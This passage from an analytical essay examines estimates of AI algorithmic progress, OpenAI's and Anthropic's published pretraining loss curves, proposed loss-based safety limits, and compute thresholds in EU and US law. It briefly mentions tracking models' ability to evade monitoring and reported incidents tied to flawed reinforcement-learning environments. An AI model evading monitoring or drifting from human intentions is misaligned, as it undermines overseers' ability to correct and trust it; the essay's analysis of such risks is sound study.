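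An earlier version of the study, which Gundlach and colleagues summarized for a 2026 conference, put the extrapolated total for 2023 at 6,930, twice the current figure. In that version, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer at the easier loss target and 26 times as much at the harder one, compared with 7.9 and 29 now. Although both measured gains rose, the ratio between them fell from 4.1 to 3.7, so the Transformer's advantage now grows more slowly with compute. Extending that slower growth to 2023 would lower the advantage by only roughly 30 percent, so other revisions must also have reduced the total.

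Changes of this size are not surprising, because the extrapolation magnifies small differences in the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues treat the modern and 2017-style Transformers as having the same exponent, though the fitted values are 0.093 and 0.089. Between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP, that small difference doubles the modern version's advantage. Using the modern Transformer's own curve would put its gain over the LSTM at about 3,600, or 7,200 with mixture of experts.

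The paper's own sensitivity test changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in each direction. When the curves still matched the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Holding the LSTM's coefficient fixed instead gave 17 to 2.16 million, but also changed the predicted losses within the experimental range. The statistical interval for the LSTM's exponent is only ±0.001, but it does not cover the more serious possibility that LSTMs with better settings, or much larger ones, would follow a different curve.

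Ho described the method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", and the extrapolation for the LSTM is even longer. The published coefficients reproduce the study's total only if 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the Transformer's compute, although the formal definition uses the older method's compute. An LSTM 1,300 times less efficient would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments. No one has trained an LSTM with anywhere near that much compute. The experiments are fairly good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute over the tested range, but only weak evidence for any particular total.

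### Rapid progress and no progress from the same models

Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same methods but 4.1 times as much compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts always doubles efficiency. Each model is therefore twice as efficient as an ordinary (dense) Transformer, and measured yearly progress is zero. Compared with an LSTM, the efficiency gain grows by about 63 percent a year. The rounded exponents give 59 percent for the 2017-style Transformer and 73 percent for the modern one.

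In the earlier version of the study, more compute alone raised the reconstructed total in the same way. The list of innovations stopped in 2023, but MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the researchers' own group, extended the calculation to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which the group took as the 2025 frontier. At about that scale, the total was more than 20,000, roughly three times the 2023 figure, although no newer methods had been added.

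Both rates can be correct because they are in different units. Using the modern Transformer's curve, and leaving out the constant factor for mixture of experts, the two calculations for one year are:

| | Compared with an LSTM | Compared with a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 4.1 times | 4.1 times |
| Growth in the efficiency gain | 1.73 times | None |
| Growth in effective compute | 7.1 times | 4.1 times |
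| Exponent relating effective compute to loss | 0.067 | 0.093 |
| Fall in loss above the floor | 12% | 12% |

Effective compute grows faster when measured in LSTM units, but each additional unit reduces loss by less. A forecaster who combined the 7.1-fold growth from the first column with the exponent of 0.093 from the second would wrongly predict a 17 percent fall in loss.

When a question is about models that already exist, stating the reference algorithm is enough to make the question clear, though the answer may still be uncertain. For example, a historian can ask how much compute an LSTM would have needed to match a 2023 model, and an economist can compare two developers' methods in the same year at the same scale. The answer can also differ between large and small developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer training with 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained only a factor of 20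 from better methods since 2012.

Even with a stated reference, the past rate is not a reliable forecast, because the 73 percent depends on how fast compute grows. If compute only doubled every year, the gain over the LSTM would grow by 31 percent a year. If compute stopped growing, the gain would too, and extending the old trend would overestimate progress. The gain over the LSTM also does not indicate whether researchers will find something better than the current Transformer.

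The zero-growth result depends on mixture of experts giving the same gain at every level of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found the gain increases with compute. One estimated a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 times at 10²⁰, so they disagree considerably about its size. If either is right, the developer in the example would make some progress even when measured against a dense Transformer, though the rate would still depend on its compute.

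Forethought also compares progress with and without growth in compute. With growth, efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the earlier version of the study. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency rose 155-fold in total, which Forethought converts to a doubling time of about 13 months. Spreading that gain over 2012 to 2023 gives a doubling time of 18 months. Neither of these last two figures describes steady progress, because most of the gain came from the switch to the Transformer.

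### Whether the estimates count data or algorithms

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the earlier rate of roughly 3 times a year is misleading because efficiency gains depend on scale. Suppose Transformers were *N* times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scales and 10*N* times as efficient at 2025 scales. The measured gain would then have grown tenfold, or 39 percent a year, even if developers had changed nothing except the amount of compute. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, total less than a factor of 10.

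A commenter was not sure that this error would affect Epoch AI's method, because its data include many models released after 2018 with different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, a regression should find no progress. That is true for a sample of only Transformers. But the dataset begins in 2012, and a formula that gives LSTMs and Transformers the same exponents can make a change in slope look like progress over time.

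Another commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations, while the field had produced more than 40. The commenter listed many that the study had left out, including Muon, an optimizer supposedly worth a factor of 2 by itself. One of the study's authors replied that Muon and several others on the list came after 2023, outside the period the team was trying to explain. This is a fair defence of the reconstruction, but it means the study provides little evidence about the rate of progress since 2023.

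Byrnes also distinguishes better algorithms from better data. Ho and colleagues measured perplexity on fixed texts, and Byrnes thinks better training data improves perplexity only slightly. Better data can raise benchmark scores much more. Perplexity studies and benchmark studies may therefore give different rates even if neither contains an error.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate data from algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model, and the texts ranged from pages linked from Reddit to heavily filtered web scrapes. Loss on one fixed text would have favored models trained on similar text, so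 they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44 over six years.

These figures apply to small models, and data may matter less at larger scales. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits from careful filtering, while a large one can learn from more varied text and may run out of the best material. Patel and Han also think the 3.7 understates the value of work on models. Much of that work made large training runs possible by preventing numerical failures and memory shortages, but did not reduce the FLOP needed for a small run.

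Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used a public competition with fixed data and model size. Contestants try to train a GPT-2-style model of about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100s. By 2026 they had reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 30. Gundlach treated the starting model as representative of 2019 and calculated that the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.6 a year.

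| Estimate | Period | What improved | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2012 to 2023 | Methods | 155 | 1.6 |
| Gundlach, from the competition | 2019 to 2026 | Methods | 30 | 1.6 |
| Patel and Han, model recipes | 2019 to 2025 | Methods | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Patel and Han, texts | 2019 to 2025 | Data | 12 | 1.5 |
| Patel and Han, both combined | 2019 to 2025 | Methods and data | 44 | 1.9 |

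The first two rates agree partly by coincidence. Much of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM, whereas the competition began with a Transformer. The study's experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, when they compare only Transformers. The competition, which also compares only Transformers, did not start until 2024, but its average rate would produce a 6.77-fold gain over four years. Some winning entries relied on tricks that may not work at other sizes. Patel and Han used general-purpose recipes, which may partly explain their lower figure.

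Even the meaning of "better data" is disputed. Gundlach estimates that including data would add another factor of about 10 to the competition's gain, raising the rate to about 2.2 times a year. Andrej Karpathy, who has re-created GPT-2 several times, matched its smallest version on one language test with fewer than 10 billion tokens. OpenAI may have used 100 billion, many of them repeats of the same text. It could have avoided much of that training by collecting more text and repeating it less, even if the quality had stayed the same. Gundlach attributes only a factor of 2 to 4 to quality at a fixed dataset size, so the division between data and algorithms depends partly on whether knowledge of how to use data is counted as data or as algorithms.

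### Progress if compute stopped growing

If the largest past gains required more compute, a shortage of compute might slow progress in methods as well. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine this in a model of AI systems that help to improve AI. Researchers usually write capability as efficiency times training compute, *A* × *T*, and treat whatever compute does not explain as efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues consider this formula wrong if efficiency gains depend on scale, and offer an extreme alternative:

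capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *A* is 1,000 and *T* is 10. Capability is then 10 × 10, or 100, and better methods have no effect. Doubling compute to 20 raises capability to 400. In this case, researchers could discover excellent methods and still have to wait for enough chips to use them.

But the same economists point out that developers may have found methods suited to large scales because they were scaling up. They had little reason to look for methods that work best in small runs, and they couldn't test methods that needed more compute than they had. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a stronger incentive to look for improvements at a fixed scale. Economists call this effect of incentives on innovation directed technical change.

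The evidence is also subject to a selection effect. Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements that had become historically important, and developers who were scaling up would have kept the ones that worked well in large models. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scales but not at large ones.

Forethought argues that scale dependence makes past progress a less reliable guide to the future, and that the error could go in either direction. Removing the effect of growth in compute lowers the historical rate, which suggests slower progress if compute stops growing. But each new scale may also make a different set of useful methods available, so if compute stops growing at a much larger scale than today's, researchers might find more improvements there than expected from the record at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

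The training competition provides some evidence for the economists' view. With fixed data and a nearly fixed model size, contestants achieved a 30-fold improvement in about two years. Some of that came from applying methods that others had published since 2019, and the target was a single loss value that anyone could check within minutes or hours. Gundlach found similar gains in a version of the competition with a model of about 350 million parameters, but even that model is hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3.

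## The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026

Contestants in the GPT-2 competition could all aim for one loss value because they used the same test text. The largest developers kept the losses of their commercial models secret, so outsiders had to infer progress from benchmark scores and estimated compute. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. A base model has finished pretraining but has not yet had reinforcement learning. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December.

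OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 (perplexity 2.7) for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 (perplexity 2.1) for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

### The case for loss as a shared measure

Pachocki argues from the fact that prediction and compression are equivalent. A program can store a token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that a model gave it, so better predictions let the program store text in fewer bits. With the same tokenizer, the compressed size is proportional to the loss, and a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would make the compressed code about 16 percent smaller. Pachocki sees most other AI techniques as ways to use the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor,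 and therefore considers progress in compression the key to understanding how AI advances.

Pachocki wanted developers to compare their models by loss and to use loss in shared safety standards. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior.

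Measuring loss doesn't require choosing a pass mark or a reference algorithm, which are some of the choices that make efficiency estimates so uncertain. Loss also reflects both better methods and larger training runs. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Tenobrus, a researcher at the independent evaluator METR, who doubted that loss was exactly the right measure but considered it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seemed to come from using compute more efficiently.

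It is harder to know what a particular loss means in practice. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Without such predictions, a company can rank its base models by loss but has little basis for deciding where to set a limit.

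### A bend in the line in February 2026

Two days after OpenAI's release, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

An analyst making this kind of fit usually puts the bend where it brings the line closest to the data. The date is then estimated from the same few points as the slopes, so a statistical test that treated February as chosen in advance would overstate the evidence for a break. At least six of the 13 models came out before 2026, so the slope of the steep part is an imprecise estimate from at most seven models spread over about nine months.

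Cotra and Denain left an unreleased internal model from November 2026 out of the fit. Its loss was even lower, so including it would probably have made the line steeper. But the chart plots released models by release date and the internal model by evaluation date, and companies often hold a model for months before releasing it. If the usual delay were four months, the internal model would appear four months too early relative to the others, a difference of about 0.05 in loss at the recent pace.

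The ratio of 7.1 also depends on the slow part of the line. Most of the early progress was a single fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Over the next two years, loss fell only from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.902 for o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. That is about 0.004 a year, and dividing the later slope by it would give a ratio of about 40, though this estimate is very rough because it uses two rounded values and skips GPT-4.5, which did better than o3. The result suggests that the ratio is a poor summary, since any rate looks large next to almost no change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR itself gives a range of about 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend.

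### Converting loss into compute

A sevenfold change in the slope of loss does not mean a sevenfold change in the growth of effective compute. The scaling law *L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α) can convert one into the other. If loss falls from *L*₁ to *L*₂, subtracting *E* from both and dividing gives:

*C*₂ ÷ *C*₁ = ((*L*₁ − *E*) ÷ (*L*₂ − *E*))^(1/α)

The answer depends heavily on the irreducible loss *E*, which nobody can observe directly. In an invented example, loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45 and the exponent α is 0.1:

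| Irreducible loss | Ratio of losses above the floor | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 ÷ 0.45 = 1.11 | 2.9 times |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ÷ 0.25 = 1.20 | 6.2 times |
| 0.3 | 0.20 ÷ 0.15 = 1.33 | 17.8 times |

The same fall in loss corresponds to more compute when it removes a larger share of the reducible loss. Raising the ratio to the tenth power then makes a modest difference large.

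For OpenAI's models, the exponent is uncertain too. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a loss of about 0.904. The fall from there to 0.76 would be equivalent to these increases in compute:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Exponent of 0.1 | Exponent of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 times | 32 times |
| 0.3 | 15 times | 230 times |
| 0.5 | 82 times | 6,700 times |

These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI has not published a scaling law for this text. Even with a published law, the equivalent compute could differ between code and other text, just as a compute saving can differ between HumanEval and MMLU.

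The conversion is more useful for checking whether an explanation is plausible. When effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the gap between loss and its floor shrinks by a constant percentage, so loss should fall by less each year. OpenAI's yearly falls got larger instead. The slow period also implies surprisingly little growth in effective compute. With an exponent of 0.1 and a floor of 0.5, a fall from 0.90 to 0.878 in one year means growth of only 1.8 times, while estimates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* imply 10 to 30 times a year for the largest models. For even a tenfold increase to produce so small a fall, the floor would have to be about 0.79, and OpenAI's models have since gone below that. An exponent of 0.05 would allow a floor of 0.70, but OpenAI expects to reach that level too. Unless something is wrong with the loss data, the effective compute behind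 OpenAI's base models therefore probably grew much more slowly than the general trend between 2023 and 2025.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

One possibility is that AI systems have started to speed up the research that produces their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. But this evidence is about capability at Anthropic, not OpenAI's pretraining. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

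nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread begun in 2024, suggests another cause for Anthropic's speed-up. The argument uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On that index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in pace only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. This cannot explain OpenAI's loss curve, because base models have had no reinforcement learning, but it does weaken the case for assuming that AI-assisted research is behind every recent acceleration.

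OpenAI may instead have delayed larger pretraining runs and then released several years of improvements together. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while OpenAI's models improved through reasoning and other later training. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that reached 0.876 in early 2025. GPT-5.5 has a similar loss, so part of the fall in 2026 only recovered a level that OpenAI had already reached. If researchers kept finding better methods but OpenAI had not yet used them in a large base model, steady progress would look like a flat line followed by a steep one. The fall to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to late 2026.

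The slow growth in effective compute implied by the scaling law fits this explanation well. Knowing each model's training compute would allow a better test, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That chart would show whether loss in 2026 fell much more than the increase in training compute would predict, which would mean that OpenAI's methods had suddenly improved. It still could not distinguish new discoveries from older ones that OpenAI had held back.

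The test text could also have distorted the curve. OpenAI acknowledges that it held out little text, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI risk, worried that the curve's shape might be a measurement artifact. Ord also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's codebase even if they had improved less elsewhere.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against that second concern. Ivanov tested 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download on collections of code, web text and miscellaneous material. Losses on the three collections were strongly correlated. The choice of code is therefore less likely to have caused a large distortion, but OpenAI's data mix may have changed more than those of the open models.

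OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, which could have affected the early part of the curve if the chart does not correct for it. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 910 ÷ 950, or 0.96 per token. An increase of that size would have hidden more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. It could make the flat period look flatter than it was, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again.

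Anthropic's curve is a partial check on OpenAI's because it comes from different models and different text. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps partly because it had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. Comparing the curves makes it less likely that a flaw in OpenAI's test text fully explains the bend in its curve. It also suggests that the bend is so sharp because of when OpenAI decided to train larger or better base models.

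### Why capability indexes did not bend at the same time

Techkoll reports that METR found no break around February 2026 in either ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI). One might expect a break if base models suddenly improved that month, since the models built from them could improve faster too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the modeling method behind MCI.

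On 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation in a METR research note. Models differ in how well their base model predicts text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before answering. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so an improvement in either can raise a score. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

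An index that combines gains from better base models with gains from better use of output tokens could hide a break in the loss trend. Suppose the index rises by 15 points in each of two years. A better base model contributes 2 points in the first year and 10 in the second, while better use of output tokens contributes 13 and then 5. Loss would fall much faster in the second year, but the index would rise in a straight line.

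The note offers a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. But the history of the two measures is consistent with it. Capabilities accelerated in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measure that showed no acceleration was an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. Whether a capability index shows acceleration can therefore depend partly on how many attempts and which tools its tests allow.

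An index may also miss a real break because its scores are uncertain. On 4 November 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry revised ECI to use a Bayesian model, which Epoch AI credits on its *Publications* page with "better-justified uncertainty estimates" and direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian model gives each AI system a range of plausible scores, with a probability for each. Analysts can then estimate how likely one system is to be better than another, instead of comparing two central estimates. If the ranges are wide and there are only a few new systems, the data could fit either a straight line or a moderate bend. More careful uncertainty estimates would reveal this ambiguity, but ECI would still not measure pretraining.

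### Kaplan's reply

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many far less. This threshold is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so Anthropic's recent progress has not depended on exceptionally large training runs.

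The two curves don't show which company has the better base model. Each company measured loss on its own code, so a difference in values could come from the code rather than the models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that only the slopes are comparable. But the slopes also depend on the code. If one company's code were so predictable that every loss was half as large, the slope would be half as large too. It is safer to compare how the slope changes within each curve. To compare the values directly, both companies would have to test their models on the same text and calculate loss per character instead of per token.

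Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's release and called loss an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan's main objection to using it as a limit was that it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's own capability index (AECI):

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
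| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but their scores differed by 15.5 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also thought that companies could easily evade a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a developer might change its training method so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z because it assigns that letter zero probability. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could otherwise be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that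 trick but might miss a subtler one.

The last objection was that a limit on pretraining, though meant to improve safety, would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considered reinforcement learning more likely than pretraining to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, and reported evidence that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents.

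Kaplan proposed tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover much of what loss leaves out, but bring back the problems of choosing tests and interpreting scores that Pachocki's measure was supposed to avoid. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how uncertain an estimate of research acceleration can be, even for an evaluator with access to internal data.

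### How much a limit on loss might slow progress

Ivanov's study gives a rough estimate of what would happen if developers froze pretraining loss and kept improving everything else. The 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicted each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date:

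ECI score = constant + *a* × loss + *b* × release date

Here *b* is the yearly improvement among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so models with the same loss improved 52 percent as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. On these figures, a limit on loss could at most halve the rate of progress.

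Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to the leading commercial models. The estimate comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining too. Under a limit, they would probably move researchers and chips to reinforcement learning, and capabilities might then rise faster than 6.9 points a year. Developers might progress more slowly if they used less compute for reinforcement learning because they could no longer start from better base models. Ivanov added that even halving the pace would be better than doing nothing, and might be the right amount.

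As with training compute, a constant error in the loss would leave the trend intact but change the date at which a company reaches a fixed limit. If a change of tokenizer raised every later loss by 0.05, the company would reach the limit about four months later with loss falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, and more than two years later at the earlier rate of 0.022.

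## Compute limits in law and company policy

Lawmakers who wanted to single out the most powerful AI models used training compute, not loss, as the measure. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in California law. A developer's legal duties depend on whether its model is above or below the threshold.

### The EU's line at 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up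 to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The compute limit is a first filter. A developer can argue that its model is above the limit but not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and comply in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

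The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how to count. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities:

| Computation | Included? |
|---|---|
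| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during reinforcement learning | No |
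| Evaluations, failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Repeated calculations that save memory | No |

Some of these choices can determine whether a model exceeds the limit. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, at about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is well under the limit because the rules exclude the training of its teacher model, Behemoth. But Behemoth also generated the outputs that Maverick learned from, which took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if Behemoth processed as many tokens as in its own training. Maverick would exceed the limit if those outputs count as private synthetic data, which the guidelines leave unclear.

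Merged models raise a similar problem. If a developer merges ten models, each trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the Commission's rule counts the total, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends counting only the largest model's FLOP, which here would leave the merged model below the threshold. The study argues that merging mostly reuses existing capabilities, but acknowledges that developers might use such a rule to hide FLOP.

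The research exclusion may also become harder to apply. It covers compute that improves a model only through lessons learned by humans. If AI agents run the experiments and choose the training method, it is unclear whether the exclusion still covers their compute.

### The 30 percent margin

Developers may use any estimation method, including the two that Epoch AI uses, which count either operations or chip time. The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgment, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A reported 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP is compatible with a true value between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.17 × 10²⁵. Developers above the threshold must report their compute to two significant figures, which suggests more precision than the rule requires.

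The Commission's guidelines set a second, lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model that generates language, images or video is probably general-purpose. In an example from the annex, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, or 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP at an assumed utilization of 50 percent. At 40 percent, the total would be 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold.

A 30 percent margin of error seems reasonable for a developer with its own records. Erben and colleagues compared a simple compute estimate for Llama 3.1-405B with a more detailed one and found a difference of about 6 percent. They still advised the EU to allow a margin of error, because software settings and hardware details make every count an approximation.

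Outsiders estimate training compute much less accurately than developers do. According to the technology news site The Stack, Epoch AI identified at least 201 models above the 10²³ FLOP threshold and another 126 that might be. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-4's training compute includes both 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator that suspects a false report therefore needs the developer's records, or data from the company that rented out the chips.

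Erben and colleagues also suggested investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would catch some false reports, but it would also flag honest developers with good methods, because efficiency varies so much between models.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike the EU's rules, the statute has no margin of error or list of exclusions, so developers must decide more of the details themselves.

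New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that used both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which addressed the gap in the EU's counting rule. Hochul then agreed with legislators on amendments to bring the law closer to California's.

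The effect of a cost test also changes over time as chips improve. Performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by a factor of about 1.49 a year, so a training run that cost $100 million when the bill passed might cost $67 million a year later. A developer could repeat the same run and no longer meet the definition.

### How quickly a fixed limit changes its meaning

An error in counting affects which models are over the line today. Gains in training efficiency change what the line means, because developers can build more capable models with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to fall by 30 percent is:

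years = ln(1 ÷ 0.7) ÷ ln *g*

EU legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The table applies several rates to a model that needed exactly 10²⁵ FLOP at that time:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for a 30 percent fall | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 9 months | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3 times | 3.9 months | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10 times | 1.9 months | 1.0 × 10²² FLOP |
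| 60 times | 1 month | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The first rate comes from the strictest definition in the debate about GPT-3, and the last is Scher's highest headline estimate. At 10 times a year, a developer could now match the 2023 model with a tenth of the compute that the Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Some of these rates may not have held for three years, and they partly reflect developers learning from stronger models' outputs. But even at 1.6 times a year, the drift exceeds the counting margin within nine months. It is therefore much clearer which of the two problems matters more than how large the efficiency gain is.

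Accurate counting still matters for fairness between developers. Drift in what the limit means affects two companies equally if they finish similar models in the same month. But if one reports 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other 1.05 × 10²⁵, only the second has to notify the Commission, even though the difference is well within the margin of error in counting.

### Should the limit rise or fall?

Whether a compute limit should fall as models need less compute depends on which models the law is meant to cover. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the limit would now have to be 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP to cover every model as capable as a 10²⁵ FLOP model of 2023. A law meant to cover only the most advanced models would need a limit that rises with the largest training runs. If those runs became 4 to 5 times larger each year, the limit would now be between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 1,700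 times the lower figure.

The AI Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" refers to the most advanced models, which favors the aim of covering those models over that of covering a fixed capability. The European Commission accordingly expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to change over time. But the Act also lets the Commission adjust the compute limit for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. If the aim were to cover a fixed capability, those improvements would be a reason to lower the limit.

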